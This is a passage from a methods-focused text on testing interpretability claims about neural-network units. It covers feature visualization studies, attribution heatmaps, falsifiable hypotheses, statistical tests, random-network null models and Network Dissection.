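Inception V1 is an old and fairly small network. Bigger networks might have clearer units, because they have more units available for each feature and because networks trained on more data tend to make decisions more like people's. *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested this by applying the two-photograph task to 767 units from nine networks. The networks had between 6.8 million and 89 million weights and were trained on between about a million and 400 million images. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

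With photographs as references, people predicted unit responses with around 80% accuracy for all nine networks. They did worse on the two most modern designs than on Inception V1. Networks that labelled images more accurately, or whose decisions were more like people's, didn't have units that people found easier to predict. This limits the argument that a network which behaves as we do probably uses our concepts. Human-like behaviour might still come from human-like features spread over many units, but it is not a reason to trust a label on a single unit.

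In the same study, people's accuracy depended heavily on the use of extreme images. For two of the networks, the researchers replaced the test photographs with less extreme ones and left the references unchanged. In the mildest version, they drew the strongly activating photograph from the 99th percentile, so it still activated the unit more strongly than 99% of photographs do. Accuracy still dropped sharply, and dropped further at the 95th and 85th percentiles. With optimized images as references, people were close to chance once the test photographs were less extreme. Klindt and colleagues found a similar decline with their program.

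The distribution of activations had a single peak and tapered off smoothly, with no separate cluster at the top. This gave no sign that a unit did one thing at the top of its range and something quite different below it, which might have made the harder test unfair. Almost every unit became harder to predict, so a few bad units did not cause the decline. Doing well on the easy version did not guarantee doing well on the harder one. A label based on the nine images that activate a unit most may therefore fail on the photographs that activate it only fairly strongly, which are far more numerous and which the classifier also has to label.

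### Changing the picture without changing the network's behaviour

The human studies measure how much people learn from the pictures. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) asked whether the pictures have to reflect what a unit does. They built a network in which one unit responds to feathers in photographs, but its feature visualization shows a donut.

Geirhos and colleagues added a small classifier that distinguishes photographs from the synthetic images produced during visualization. This is easy because the synthetic images start as noise and never look quite like photographs. The added circuit passes on the activation of an existing feather unit when the input is a photograph, and that of a donut unit when the input is synthetic. The visualization is therefore optimized using only the donut unit's activation. They did this for the whole last layer of Inception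 V1, and also made the units' visualizations show the *Mona Lisa*. Rearranging all the visualizations in that layer reduced the network's ImageNet accuracy only from 69.1% to 68.7%.

They also found a method that needs no classifier. Optimized images usually activate a unit much more strongly than any photograph does, so an added component can stay inactive up to the highest activation that photographs reach and take over above it. In another network, ResNet-50, this gave all 512 units in a layer nearly identical optimized images without changing the network's accuracy.

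Nobody tampers with most networks in this way, so the demonstration only shows that a visualization can misrepresent a unit's ordinary behaviour. To find out whether this happens in an untampered network, Geirhos and colleagues tested visualizations of Inception V1's class units. If a visualization for "cat" shows what makes the network classify photographs as cats, it should activate roughly the same units throughout the network as those photographs do. They scored the similarity so that 1 meant as similar as two photographs of the same class and 0 meant as similar as photographs of different classes, such as a cat and a pizza. The score was close to 0 throughout roughly the first two-thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third.

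Geirhos and colleagues conclude that feature visualization doesn't explain how networks process natural images. That is a strong conclusion to draw from one network and one visualization method, and a picture could contain a recognizable cat even though the network processes it differently from natural images. But the result undermines the common inference that, because a picture for "cat" shows ears and whiskers, the network recognizes photographs of cats by combining units for ears and whiskers. Freiesleben and König offer a general reason to expect such differences in processing. Activation maximization probes a network on inputs unlike any it was trained on, and on such inputs even networks with the same training data and similar accuracy produce different outputs.

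Geirhos and colleagues also prove a limit on how well a visualization can predict a unit's activations. They treat the unit as a function *f* that assigns an activation to every possible image, and suppose that a perfect visualization reveals the images with the highest and lowest activations, together with those two values. Predicting the midpoint, (*f*max + *f*min) / 2, for every other image doesn't require the images and is never wrong by more than half the range. The visualization can't guarantee a smaller error, because for any rule that turns it into predictions, there is another function with exactly the same visualization on which the rule is wrong by at least half the range for some image. This remains true even if the function is known to be a neural network. For most of the kinds of function they considered, including neural networks, the visualization doesn't even guarantee a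 correct answer to whether a new image's activation is closer to the maximum or the minimum.

It is a bit like knowing only a country's highest and lowest points, from which you can infer little about the land between them. The theorem is about guarantees, though, and trained units are not arbitrary functions. They aren't the worst case either, or Borowski and colleagues' participants could not have reached 82%. The theorem does rule out trusting a picture without further knowledge of how the unit behaves, and that knowledge has to come from other experiments.

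### Using pictures to find hypotheses

Defenders of feature visualization can accept much of this. Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert wrote in 2017 that the method would never give a fully satisfactory understanding by itself. They also described ways to reduce some of the errors. One is to generate several images for a unit at once and reward differences between them. If nine images differ in colour, texture and background but all contain a wing, the unit is less likely to be responding to feathers or sky. Another is to look at photographs from the whole range of activations, which would reveal the fans and venetian blinds that a unit responds to less strongly.

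Both should lower the probability of seeing a wing-like pattern when the label is wrong, which was 0.6 in the example, but the evidence so far is mixed on how much. Borowski and colleagues found that nine references tended to help more than one, and that adding the least activating images also helped, especially with photographs. But in the occlusion experiment, where people had to predict which part of an image mattered, the optimized references were already nine deliberately varied images. A mixture of five photographs and four optimized images also gave 67% accuracy, so combining the two kinds brought no measurable benefit.

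Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualizations to explore a network, not to confirm claims about it, and always alongside other methods such as photographs. They add that someone with access to a network can manipulate which photographs activate a unit most. An auditor who didn't train the network therefore can't rely on visualizations, photographs or the two together. Freiesleben and König are less worried about manipulation. They point out that any simple explanation of a complicated network leaves things out, and that fooling many different techniques at once is much harder than fooling one. That is a reason to collect different kinds of evidence. The best-studied units, such as curve detectors, are supported by much more than their pictures.

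Even weak evidence is useful for exploration. A rise from 0.20 to 0.27 may be enough to decide which of several units to test first, though it doesn't justify calling a unit a "wing neuron" in a publication.

### Heatmaps that fall on the object

An *attribution method* scores each pixel in a photograph for its contribution to the network's label and displays the scores as a heatmap. The heatmap shows where the evidence for the label seems to lie, but not which visual property the network used. If the heatmap for "sparrow" covers the bird's wing, the network could be responding to the wing's outline, its colour or the texture of its feathers, so the heatmap doesn't establish that the network recognized the sparrow by its wing.

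Researchers often judge attribution methods by how well their heatmaps overlap with regions people have marked as important. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2022), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, object that this assumes the classifier relies on human-like features. If a classifier recognizes seagulls by the sky behind them, an accurate heatmap would highlight the sky and score badly, while a method that just traced the most prominent object would score well. If researchers choose a method because its heatmaps fall on the parts people consider important, they can't use those heatmaps as evidence that the network relies on the same parts. Some attribution methods even produce similar heatmaps after researchers have randomized the network's weights.

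Freiesleben and König describe the same mistake as confusing a justification, which gives good reasons for a decision, with an explanation, which gives the actual reasons. The wing is a good reason to call something a bird, whether or not the network used it.

Colin and colleagues proposed measuring how well heatmaps help people predict a classifier's labels, which doesn't require the classifier to be human-like or even correct. Participants study some photographs with the classifier's labels and heatmaps, then predict its labels for new photographs without heatmaps. If they have learned from the heatmaps how the classifier works, they should predict better than people who saw only the photographs and labels. The study recruited 1,150 participants and used three tasks. As a control, some people saw maps of what stands out to the eye in each photograph, which carry no information about the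 classifier.

One task used a classifier that distinguished huskies from wolves by the background. By the last of three sessions, people who had seen Grad-CAM heatmaps correctly predicted 84% of its answers, compared with 63% for people who had seen none. The heatmaps were useful because they highlighted the snow and grass. They would have scored poorly for this on a benchmark based on human annotations of the animals. Heatmaps also helped people predict the answers of a classifier for leaves, which non-experts find hard to tell apart, but the gain was smaller.

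On the third task, which used ImageNet photographs that the classifier had mislabelled half of the time, none of the six attribution methods improved people's predictions overall. Colin and colleagues also found that measures of *faithfulness*, which typically record how far the classifier's confidence falls when the highest-scoring pixels are removed, didn't predict when heatmaps would help people. Measures of heatmap complexity, or of how hard it was to tell what in the highlighted region mattered, better predicted where the methods would fail.

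## Writing hypotheses that the data can reject

The claim "this unit is a wing detector" is hard to disprove. If the unit doesn't respond to some wings, a supporter can reply that it detects only one kind of wing, and if removing it changes nothing, that other units detect wings too. Freiesleben complains that researchers are vague about what it means for a network to represent a concept, and so offer anecdotes instead of testable hypotheses. He proposes a definition under which part of a network must meet two conditions to represent a concept.

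The first is *coactivation*, meaning that the part is active when instances of the concept are present. The second is *functional role*, meaning that removing or altering the part removes or changes the concept's contribution to the prediction. For example, the variable *m* in Newton's law of gravity represents mass because increasing *m* increases the predicted pull. A wing unit should be more active when a wing is visible, and removing the unit should take away some or all of the benefit the classifier got from wings.

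A system can meet one condition and fail the other. Lovering and Pavlick (2022) found this in *Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks*, which turned the philosopher Jerry Fodor's account of concepts into four pass-or-fail tests. They drew simple shapes in 18 invented classes, each defined by a layout, a shape and a type of edge. For example, a "dax" is a horizontal arrangement of ovals with clean edges. They then tested five image networks by training simple classifiers on the networks' activations.

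One test used pairs of images that differed only in a defining property, and the systems labelled about 98% of these images correctly. Another checked whether a detector for a property such as "vertical" worked on classes it had not been trained on. The third removed the information about one property and checked that the others were still detectable. The systems largely passed these three tests, but they all failed the fourth, in which removing the information about a property should have left them unable to tell apart classes that differ only in that property. Lovering and Pavlick can't say whether the predictions relied on a different part of the activations or the removal method was inadequate. Either way, detecting a concept in a network's activations did not establish that the network's predictions depended on that concept.

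### Four claims behind the word "detector"

In its weakest sense, "wing detector" means that the unit's activation tends to be higher when a wing is visible. A shuffling test on photographs with and without wings is enough to check this.

A stronger claim is that the unit responds to wings and not to the things that usually accompany them. Testing this requires images in which wings and their usual companions appear separately, such as a wing without feathers or a clear sky without a bird. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey of work on language models, recommends testing descriptions on new positive examples and on "hard negatives", which resemble the positives but lack the named property. It adds that the controls have to preserve whatever should make no difference according to the claim. A feature for a grammatical contrast should still respond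 when the vocabulary changes, while a feature for one particular word need not. Whoever proposes the label "wing" therefore has to say beforehand whether it covers the wings of bats and aeroplanes. Otherwise they can count a response to an aeroplane as a success and the lack of one as irrelevant.

Both claims are about coactivation. To show that the classifier uses the unit, a researcher has to change the unit's activation and see whether the output changes. This experiment doesn't show what the unit represents, because removing a unit that detects feather texture could change the output just as much. It strengthens the case for a wing detector only alongside evidence that the unit responds to wings.

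Most people are interested in the claim that the classifier gives a label because of wings. If that is true, changing only the wing in a photograph should change the label or the class scores. If the wing unit is responsible, holding its activation at the original value should prevent much of that change. The claim also needs to state how large the effect is, since a classifier could use the wing unit a little while relying mainly on the beak.

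The auditor of the eagle classifier needs evidence for this last claim, but a scientist cataloguing units may need only evidence that a unit distinguishes wings from the things that usually appear with them. The survey makes a similar distinction for text. A feature may predict whether a passage is positive or negative, let researchers push the model's output in either direction, or contribute to the model's own judgement, and each claim needs a different test.

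### From a vague claim to a strong one

In *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, Leavitt and Morcos (2020) rewrite a single example to show how to strengthen a hypothesis. They start with the claim that neurons selective for particular features are "the foundation" of how a network functions. No result could contradict this claim, because it is unclear what it would mean for these neurons not to be the foundation.

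Their next version predicts that, if selectivity is important, researchers should find selective neurons. This could be false, but finding some would mean little unless researchers knew how many to expect by chance and whether they could exist even if selectivity didn't matter. Much of the evidence for named units is of this kind. The third version predicts the result of an experiment: if the network needs selective neurons for its best accuracy, removing them should make it less accurate.

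The strong version also predicts where accuracy will fall and by how much. Removing a neuron selective for curves should reduce accuracy on images of round objects, in proportion to the neuron's selectivity. The strong version is tested against a specific alternative, that the network relies on information about curves spread over many neurons. If the alternative is right, removing a direction that combines those neurons should reduce accuracy more than removing single neurons.

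For the wing unit, a researcher might write: "If the classifier gets its information about wings from this unit, removing the unit will lower accuracy by at least five percentage points on birds with spread wings, and by less than one point on birds whose wings are hidden. If the information is spread over many units, removing the layer's best wing direction will lower accuracy much more than removing the unit." These figures are invented, but any such figures would allow the data to reject the hypothesis. A similar loss on both kinds of photograph would suggest that the unit matters for something other than visible wings. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) similarly asks for a stable unit to intervene on, predictable effects and clear criteria for success or failure, and judges that many current interpretations of networks' mechanisms fall short.

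It can help to write each hypothesis in the form "if A, then B", as Cinà, Fernández-Llaneza and colleagues (2023) do in *Fixing confirmation bias in feature attribution methods via semantic match*. A specifies the cases the hypothesis covers, and B specifies what should happen in them. One of their examples, for a classifier that labels road scenes as safe or dangerous, is that if an image contains a pedestrian and a zebra crossing, at least 80% of the heatmap's total contribution should fall on the crossing. The simplest score is the proportion of images satisfying A that also satisfy B.

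Cinà and colleagues point out that such a sharp threshold treats near misses and complete failures alike. For example, two units that exceed a chosen activation on 80% of wing photographs both score 80%, even if one narrowly misses it on the rest and the other doesn't respond to them at all. The researchers therefore add a measure of how closely the results cluster around a case that fits the hypothesis, and another of how well the results separate cases that fit from cases that don't. Their procedure tests whether heatmaps behave as predicted, so any failure of the heatmaps to reflect the network also affects its results. The "if A, then B" form works equally well for activations, which researchers can measure directly.

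### Turning "non-human-like" into a null hypothesis

"The unit responds to something people don't use" covers many hypotheses, which make different predictions about whether the unit would respond to a bat. To test it, a researcher has to name specific rival cues and work out what each predicts.

Freiesleben's four kinds of features are a useful source of candidates, such as plumage patterns and sky. The outline of the whole bird is also a candidate, because even though people use it as a cue, "wing" would still be the wrong name for a unit that responded to it.

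Each rival then becomes a null hypothesis that a wing makes no difference to the unit's activation once we control for the rival cue. The sky hypothesis, for example, implies that photographs with the same amount of sky activate the unit equally whether or not they contain a wing. The plumage and outline hypotheses imply the same for images matched on plumage or outline. The combined null hypothesis is that at least one of these rivals is true.

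Statisticians call the appropriate procedure an *intersection-union test*, which *Familial inference* (2022) credits to a 1982 paper by Berger. The researcher tests each rival separately and rejects the combined null only if every rival is rejected. The overall p-value is therefore the largest of the individual ones:

*p*(overall) = max(*p*₁, *p*₂, …, *p*ₖ)

Suppose the p-values are 0.001 for sky, 0.004 for plumage and 0.03 for the bird's outline. The overall p-value is the largest of these, 0.03, so the researcher rejects the combined null at the 0.05 level. If somebody then suggests that the unit responds to branches, and the test of that rival gives 0.20, the overall p-value rises to 0.20. The researcher can then no longer reject the combined null, however small the other p-values are.

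This follows because rejecting a null hypothesis that covers several possibilities means rejecting all of them. The p-value is therefore the largest that any of the possibilities would give, as *Statistical Inference for Qualitative Interactions with Applications to Precision Medicine* (2020) explains. The researcher doesn't need the stricter threshold that running many tests usually requires. If the sky hypothesis is true, the researcher can reject the combined null only by wrongly rejecting the sky hypothesis, which happens at most 5% of the time. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (2026) similarly notes that the researcher has only one opportunity to reject the combined null by mistake.

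Requiring a feature to pass every test raises the risk of missing real wing detectors. If a real detector has an 80% chance of passing each of four independent tests, its chance of passing all four is 0.8⁴, or about 41%. Raising that to 80% requires about a 95% chance of passing each test, which takes more images or cleaner ones. Some statisticians suggest relaxing the threshold for the individual tests instead.

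Passing every test shows that wings affect the unit in a way that none of the listed cues can explain alone. The unit might also respond to sky. To claim that it doesn't, the researcher needs more than a non-significant result and has to show that any effect of sky is smaller than a limit set in advance.

The procedure also can't rule out rivals that nobody has listed. These include combinations of listed cues, such as plumage against sky, which separate tests of plumage and sky can miss. A sceptic can't reject the label merely because an unknown rival might exist, for the reasons Bausman and Halina gave about chimpanzees. But the researcher should report the result as "not explained by sky, plumage, outline or branches", so that readers can see which rivals are missing and test them.

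### A null hypothesis that was too easy to reject

A study of neuron labels shows what can happen when the null hypothesis specifies no competing explanation. Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning*, trained a network to recognize ten kinds of scene, including kitchens, bathrooms, streets and highways. They then tried to label the 64 neurons in one of its later layers. For each neuron, they collected the images that activated it to at least 80% of its maximum and those that activated it to 20% or less. A reasoning program searched about two million categories derived from Wikipedia for one that covered the objects in the first group of images but not those in the second.

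Dalal and colleagues treated the resulting labels as hypotheses and tested them on new photographs from Google Images. They considered a label confirmed if at least 80% of the photographs found by searching for it strongly activated the corresponding neuron. For each of the 20 labels that passed, they used held-back photographs to test the null hypothesis that activation does not differ between target images, found by searching for the neuron's label, and non-target images, found by searching for the other labels. They rejected the null hypothesis for 19 of the 20.

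The label for neuron 43 was "central reservation", the strip between the two sides of a major road. The test gave a p-value below 0.00001, even though the neuron was active for 85.42% of the non-target images and 97.5% of the target ones. (Dalal and colleagues describe these percentages as the share of images that reached 80% of the neuron's maximum, but the medians they report make sense only if the percentages include weaker activations.) Many of the non-target images came from searches for things such as teapots, shower stalls and wardrobes. A neuron that responded to tarmac, lane markings or open roads in general would also be more active for central reservations than for the non-target images, so the result doesn't favour "central reservation" over those alternatives.

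The high success rate is also less surprising given that the 20 labels had already passed a test on 80% of the photographs from each search. Most of them were therefore likely to do well on the other 20%. Neurons whose labels had failed, such as one labelled "dishcloth, toaster" that responded strongly to only 16% of its target images, had been excluded.

Dalal and colleagues examined some of the responses to non-target images. Neuron 1, which they labelled "crosswalk", also responded to pictures found by searching for central reservations, roads with cars and fire hydrants. They conjecture that other parts of the road activated the neuron. A better null hypothesis would be that the neuron responds equally to similar streets with and without a crosswalk.

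*A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) repeated the procedure with a different network and image collection. It confirmed 32 labels and rejected the null hypothesis for 29 of them. This is good evidence that the procedure reliably finds labels related to what activates a neuron. The repetition doesn't make any individual label more specific, because it used the same kind of comparison.

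### Choosing a measure and a minimum effect

Besides naming the rivals, the researcher has to fix the test statistic in advance. A good default for comparing two groups of images is the *area under the ROC curve*, or AUC. It is the probability that a randomly chosen wing photograph activates the unit more than a randomly chosen photograph without a wing, with ties counting as half. For *m* wing photographs and *n* others:

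AUC = (number of pairs in which the wing photograph wins + ½ × number of ties) / (*m* × *n*)

If the wing photographs give activations of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.2, and the others give 0.5 and 0.1, the wing photograph has the higher activation in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. A unit that doesn't distinguish the groups scores about 0.5, and one that separates them perfectly scores 1. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (2023) uses this measure to name units, partly because it is equivalent to the statistic of the Mann–Whitney test, which Dalal and colleagues used, and so a p-value can be calculated for it.

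A claim about where in an image the unit responds needs a measure of overlap. The usual choice is *intersection over union*, which compares the region that activates the unit (*R*) with the region a person has marked as a wing (*W*):

IoU = area of (*R* ∩ *W*) / area of (*R* ∪ *W*)

Bau and colleagues counted a unit as matching a concept if its IoU was above 0.04. Freiesleben finds this threshold surprisingly low and notes that even the best examples they display reach only about 0.30. IoU is a harsh measure, since two regions of equal size that share 46% of their area score only 0.30. But equal regions that score 0.04 share only about 8% of their area, which is too little to show that the unit responds to the concept rather than to something beside it.

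When several measures are available, the researcher should choose the main one before the test. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) describes a system that tests each proposed explanation on 12 examples that should activate the feature and 12 matched examples that should not, then scores it on seven measures. This is a sensible way to search for explanations, because the system compares several and looks for examples that distinguish them. In a final test, though, using seven measures makes it more likely that at least one result will look impressive by chance.

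A minimum effect size is necessary because a p-value depends on the number of images as well as on how well the unit separates them. The test statistics that Dalal and colleagues report imply an AUC of about 0.78 for "central reservation" and about 0.60 for another label, "slope". The slope neuron would rank a non-target image above a target image in about two out of five comparisons, yet its result was significant (p = 0.02). With enough images, even an AUC of 0.51 would be significant.

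The right minimum score depends on the claim. *Induction Meets Biology* (2026), a study of language models trained on proteins, required an AUC of at least 0.99 for two of its concepts, because neurons that passed at lower thresholds didn't reliably show the specific pattern the label implied. A researcher who only wants to know which units to examine next could accept a much lower score. It also helps to compare the result with what the same analysis would find in a network that could not have learned the concept, as *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recommends.

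Any minimum will be somewhat arbitrary. Lovering and Pavlick acknowledge this about their 75% accuracy threshold, but setting one let them report a clear failure. According to *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026), a claim that misses a numerical bar set in advance can't be quietly replaced with a weaker one. The paper credits several of its most useful results to bars that made failures unmistakable.

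### Choosing the images

The test images should come from the unit's full range of activation. Leavitt and Morcos advise researchers who present individual examples to show where those examples fall in the distribution. In their hypothetical case, a neuron responds to images of random static, but a search for its single best input may produce a plain grey square. This advice also has practical support, because Zimmermann and colleagues found that people's predictions got much worse for photographs that produced less extreme activations.

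Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, object that low activations can make interpretations ambiguous. This may be true of some units, whose weak responses could be little more than noise. The researcher can then restrict the label in advance, for example by claiming that activations in the top 10% indicate wings, and draw test images from all of that top 10%. The unit's meaning below that level is not established.

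Researchers should test a unit's name on images they didn't use to choose it. If a researcher calls a unit "wing" because its 20 most activating photographs contain wings, those photographs are bound to fit the label. Dalal and colleagues avoided this problem by naming neurons with one image collection and testing the names on another.

Ji and colleagues generate the test images instead. Their system groups the photographs that most activate a neuron, chooses candidate concepts for each group, and gives each concept to an image generator as a prompt. The *activation rate* is the proportion of generated images that activate the neuron more strongly than 99% of the original photographs do. This test can reject a label that looked plausible. One neuron had two candidate labels, both inferred from its most activating photographs. Images of "small round beards" had an activation rate of 0.26,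 while images of a "curly dense coat" had a rate of 0.98.

The accuracy of the surviving labels is less clear. On one standard network, their average activation rate was 86.29%, compared with 57.91% for the best earlier method. But Ji and colleagues discard labels whose rate is below average and then recalculate the average from the rest, which necessarily raises it. Without this verification step, their method averaged 72.87%, so verification accounts for almost half of the lead. A fair comparison would generate a second set of images for the surviving labels and apply the same filter to the earlier methods' labels.

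New images don't remove rival cues either. An image generator prompted for a curly dense coat will probably draw a dog, so a neuron that responds to dogs' faces might also score well. *Contrastive Semantic Projection* (2026) also tests labels on generated images and measures how well a neuron separates them from unrelated ones, but unrelated images are as easy to separate as the teapots were for "central reservation". To test "curly dense coat", the researcher would also need to generate images of smooth-haired dogs and curly woollen rugs.

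## Null models: running the same analysis where the concept cannot be

Besides testing a unit's label on new photographs, a researcher can run the same analysis with the original images on a system that cannot contain the concept. If the analysis finds "wing units" there too, finding one in the trained network is little evidence that the network has learned the concept.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes how neuroscientists tried the then-standard analysis of brain scans on a dead salmon in 2009. They put the salmon in a scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge the people's emotions. The analysis found spots in the salmon's brain whose activity predicted the emotional situations, because it tested many spots without correcting for the number of tests.

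The paper produces the same effect in BERT, a language model, after replacing all its weights with random numbers. It runs 300 sentences from film reviews through the random network and finds the directions along which each layer's activations vary most. Activity along several of these directions correlates with whether the review was positive, with p-values below 0.05. A network with random weights has learned nothing about film reviews, so the analysis must have produced these apparent findings.

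### Calculating a p-value from random networks

Suppose a researcher claims that one layer of a bird classifier contains a wing unit. The evidence is that the best of the layer's 512 units has an AUC of 0.91 for telling photographs with wings from those without. The researcher builds 100 networks with the same architecture, gives each its own random weights, and repeats the analysis on each network with the same photographs.

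Each repetition of the analysis has to include the search for the best unit. The figure of 0.91 came from the best of 512 units, so the researcher must also record the best of 512 units in each random copy of the network. Comparing the best trained unit with a typical random one would favour the trained network even if training had made no difference.

If *B* is the number of copies, the p-value is:

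*p* = (1 + number of copies whose result is at least as large as the observed one) / (*B* + 1)

If three of the 100 copies reach 0.91, the p-value is 4/101, or about 0.04.

The 1 added to the numerator and denominator counts the trained network itself. If training had made no difference, the trained network would be equally likely to hold any rank among the 101 networks, so it would land in the top five with probability 5/101, just under 5%. Without the added 1s, the p-value would be zero whenever no copy did as well as the trained network, and no finite number of copies can justify a p-value of zero.

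The p-value is valid for any number of copies *B*, but it can't be smaller than 1/(*B* + 1), which is about 0.048 for 20 copies and 0.0099 for 100. With 20 copies, the trained network has to beat every one to get below 0.05, because a single tie raises the p-value to 2/21, or 0.095. The p-value depends only on rank, so a network that narrowly beats all 100 copies gets the same 0.0099 as one that beats them easily. The researcher should therefore also report the size of the difference.

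*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends this test for many kinds of analysis, with a different statistic for each. For a heatmap method, the statistic could be the correlation between the heatmap's scores and how much the network's output changes when someone alters the pixels. The test usually takes little extra compute because the random copies need no training.

### Allowing for many units and concepts

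Researchers often test many units against many concepts. Bau and colleagues, for example, compared about 306,000 unit-concept pairs. The simplest way to account for so many tests is the *Bonferroni correction*, which divides the p-value threshold by the number of tests. For 306,000 pairs, a threshold of 0.05 becomes about 0.00000016. Reaching a p-value that small with the formula above would require more than six million random networks.

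A method that takes less computation is to record only the largest result from each random copy, across all units and concepts, and compare every unit-concept pair in the trained network with those 100 maxima. If training had made no difference, there would be only about a 5% chance that any pair would beat 96 or more of the maxima. This works well only if results are comparable across concepts. An AUC calculated from ten photographs varies much more by chance than one calculated from a thousand, so rare concepts could supply most of the maxima and make common ones needlessly hard to confirm.

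Both methods limit the chance of even one false positive. The *Benjamini–Hochberg procedure* instead limits the expected share of false positives among the results a researcher reports. The researcher sorts the *m* p-values from smallest to largest, chooses a tolerable share *q*, and finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th p-value is no greater than *k* × *q* / *m*. The researcher then reports the results with the *k* smallest p-values.

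Suppose ten units have p-values of 0.001, 0.008, 0.012 and 0.035, with the other six above 0.2. Without a correction, four units pass at 0.05. The Bonferroni threshold is 0.005, so only one passes. With *q* at 0.05, the Benjamini–Hochberg limits for the first four are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015 and 0.020, so three pass. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a scientist who wants a list of units to study further and can accept a few false positives. Someone who wants to publish a claim about one wing unit needs the stricter Bonferroni correction.

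These corrections address chance findings that come from running many tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* predicts that they would eliminate the weak correlations in its random BERT. They don't help when a random network gives a strong result for a systematic reason, such as information already in the input. In that case, the researcher has to compare the trained network with a suitable null model.

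### Choosing a null model

Each null model destroys some structure and keeps the rest. Beating it is evidence only for the structure it lacks.

| Null model | What stays the same | What beating it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Random weights throughout | The architecture and the images | Training produced the result |
| Random later layers, original early layers or embeddings | Whatever information enters the later layers | The trained later layers add something |
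| Random rotation of a layer | All the information in the layer | Single units match the concept better than arbitrary directions do |
| Shuffled concept labels | The network and the images | The activations vary with the concept |
| Control task with arbitrary labels | The network and the probe | The probe does more than memorize |
| Partly trained checkpoint | The architecture and the early training | Later training strengthened the result |

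An *embedding* is the list of numbers a language model uses to represent a word before any further processing. A *checkpoint* is a saved copy of the network from partway through training.

Shuffling the concept labels is the easiest of these tests to pass, because a feature that responds to anything that tends to appear with wings will pass it. Kim and colleagues included a similar safeguard in the concept-direction method they published in 2018, in which researchers also learn directions from random sets of images.

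Researchers use control tasks to check probes. A *probe* is a simple classifier that researchers train to predict, from a layer's activations, whether a concept is present, while leaving the network unchanged. A probe's accuracy may reflect something about the layer, but a flexible probe can also learn almost any rule from enough examples.

To find out how much the probe could learn by itself, researchers make up a task unrelated to what the network learned. With photographs of 200 bird species, they could toss a coin to label each species "A" or "B", then train the same kind of probe to predict the letter for new photographs of those species. The probe can succeed only by memorizing which species got which letter. If it reaches 95% accuracy for wings and 93% for the letters, its success with wings is weak evidence about how the layer represents wings. If it scored only 60% for the letters,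 the 95% would be much more informative. In language models, researchers can do the same by giving every word an arbitrary label that it keeps wherever it occurs.

Even then, later layers may not use the information that the probe found.

### Probes on trained and random language models

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the random-network test to three standard probing experiments, using 100 random networks for each. The results show how much a comparison with guessing can overstate what a network has learned.

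In the first experiment, probes classified film reviews as positive or negative using the average activations of each BERT layer on 1,000 sentences. They performed far better than random guessing at every layer. Their advantage over the random networks grew in the later layers but was not statistically significant at any layer.

Even in a random network, a sentence containing "dreadful" produces different activations from one containing "delightful", and a probe can learn which differences go with which sentiment label. High accuracy on this task is therefore not evidence that BERT's training produced a representation of sentiment. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment. The test may have missed a real difference between the trained and random networks, and the trend in the later layers suggests that there is one.

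Probes for parts of speech, such as noun and verb, gave a more favourable result. They were most accurate in BERT's middle layers, the only layers where they did significantly better than on the random networks. Even there, they beat the random networks by much less than they beat a baseline that always guesses the most common label. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it is already in the embeddings and remains after passing through random layers. The paper therefore proposes measuring what the trained layers add.

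The third experiment revisited an earlier finding that probes could predict the latitude and longitude of places from a language model's activations on their names. The researchers who found this took it as a sign that such models contain a map of the world. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* repeated the analysis on Pythia-160M, a small language model, and on random copies of it that kept the trained embeddings. It scored the probes by R², the share of the variation in the coordinates that a probe can predict.

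The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, so much of the geographical information was there before the model did any processing. Passing the embeddings through random layers lowered R² to about 0.38 by the last layer, while the trained layers raised it slightly. In the final layers, the trained model's R² was about 25 standard deviations above the average of the random copies. The trained layers therefore add geographical information, but crediting them with everything above chance would greatly overestimate how much.

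If a probe for wings is 85% accurate on a trained bird classifier and 80% accurate on copies with random weights, most of the probe's success on the trained network comes from properties of the photographs that even random filters would preserve.

### Comparing units with annotated images

Network Dissection, by Bau and colleagues, shows how a null model can help when a score is hard to judge alone. For each unit, they found the activation level that it exceeded at only 0.5% of positions across their image collection. They enlarged the unit's activation map to the size of the photograph, marked the areas above that level, and compared them with the areas people had labeled as showing a concept.

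Bau and colleagues added up the areas over all the relevant photographs to calculate the intersection over union. If a unit passed the 0.04 threshold for several concepts, they counted it as a detector of only the concept it matched best. To summarize a layer, they counted the distinct concepts that had at least one detector.

Besides objecting to the low threshold, Freiesleben points out that the method labels only a small fraction of the units, even in ResNet, the network with the most matches. Only about a quarter of the concepts match any unit in ResNet, while up to 37 units match "airplane", which is far from one unit per concept.

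The scores are low partly because of the 0.5% rule. Suppose a concept covers 10% of the image area and a unit's active areas always fall inside it. The overlap is 0.5% of the image area and the union is 10%, so the unit scores 0.05 and barely passes. If its active areas were unrelated to the concept, it would score about 0.005. For a concept that covers only 0.5% of the area, a perfect match would score 1 and an unrelated unit about 0.0025. A score of 0.04 is close to the best possible for the large concept but poor for the small one. It is well above what an unrelated unit would score on either concept if that concept were chosen in advance, but the method picks the best of 1,197 concepts.

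The rotation test avoids the question of what counts as a good score. Bau and colleagues treated the layer's 256 activations as coordinates in a 256-dimensional space and rotated the axes at random, so that each new "unit" was a mixture of all the old ones. A rotation loses no information. If *f*(*x*) stands for the layer's activations on image *x*, *g* for the rest of the network and *Q* for the rotation, the later layers can simply undo it:

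*g*(*Q*ᵀ*Q* *f*(*x*)) = *g*(*f*(*x*))

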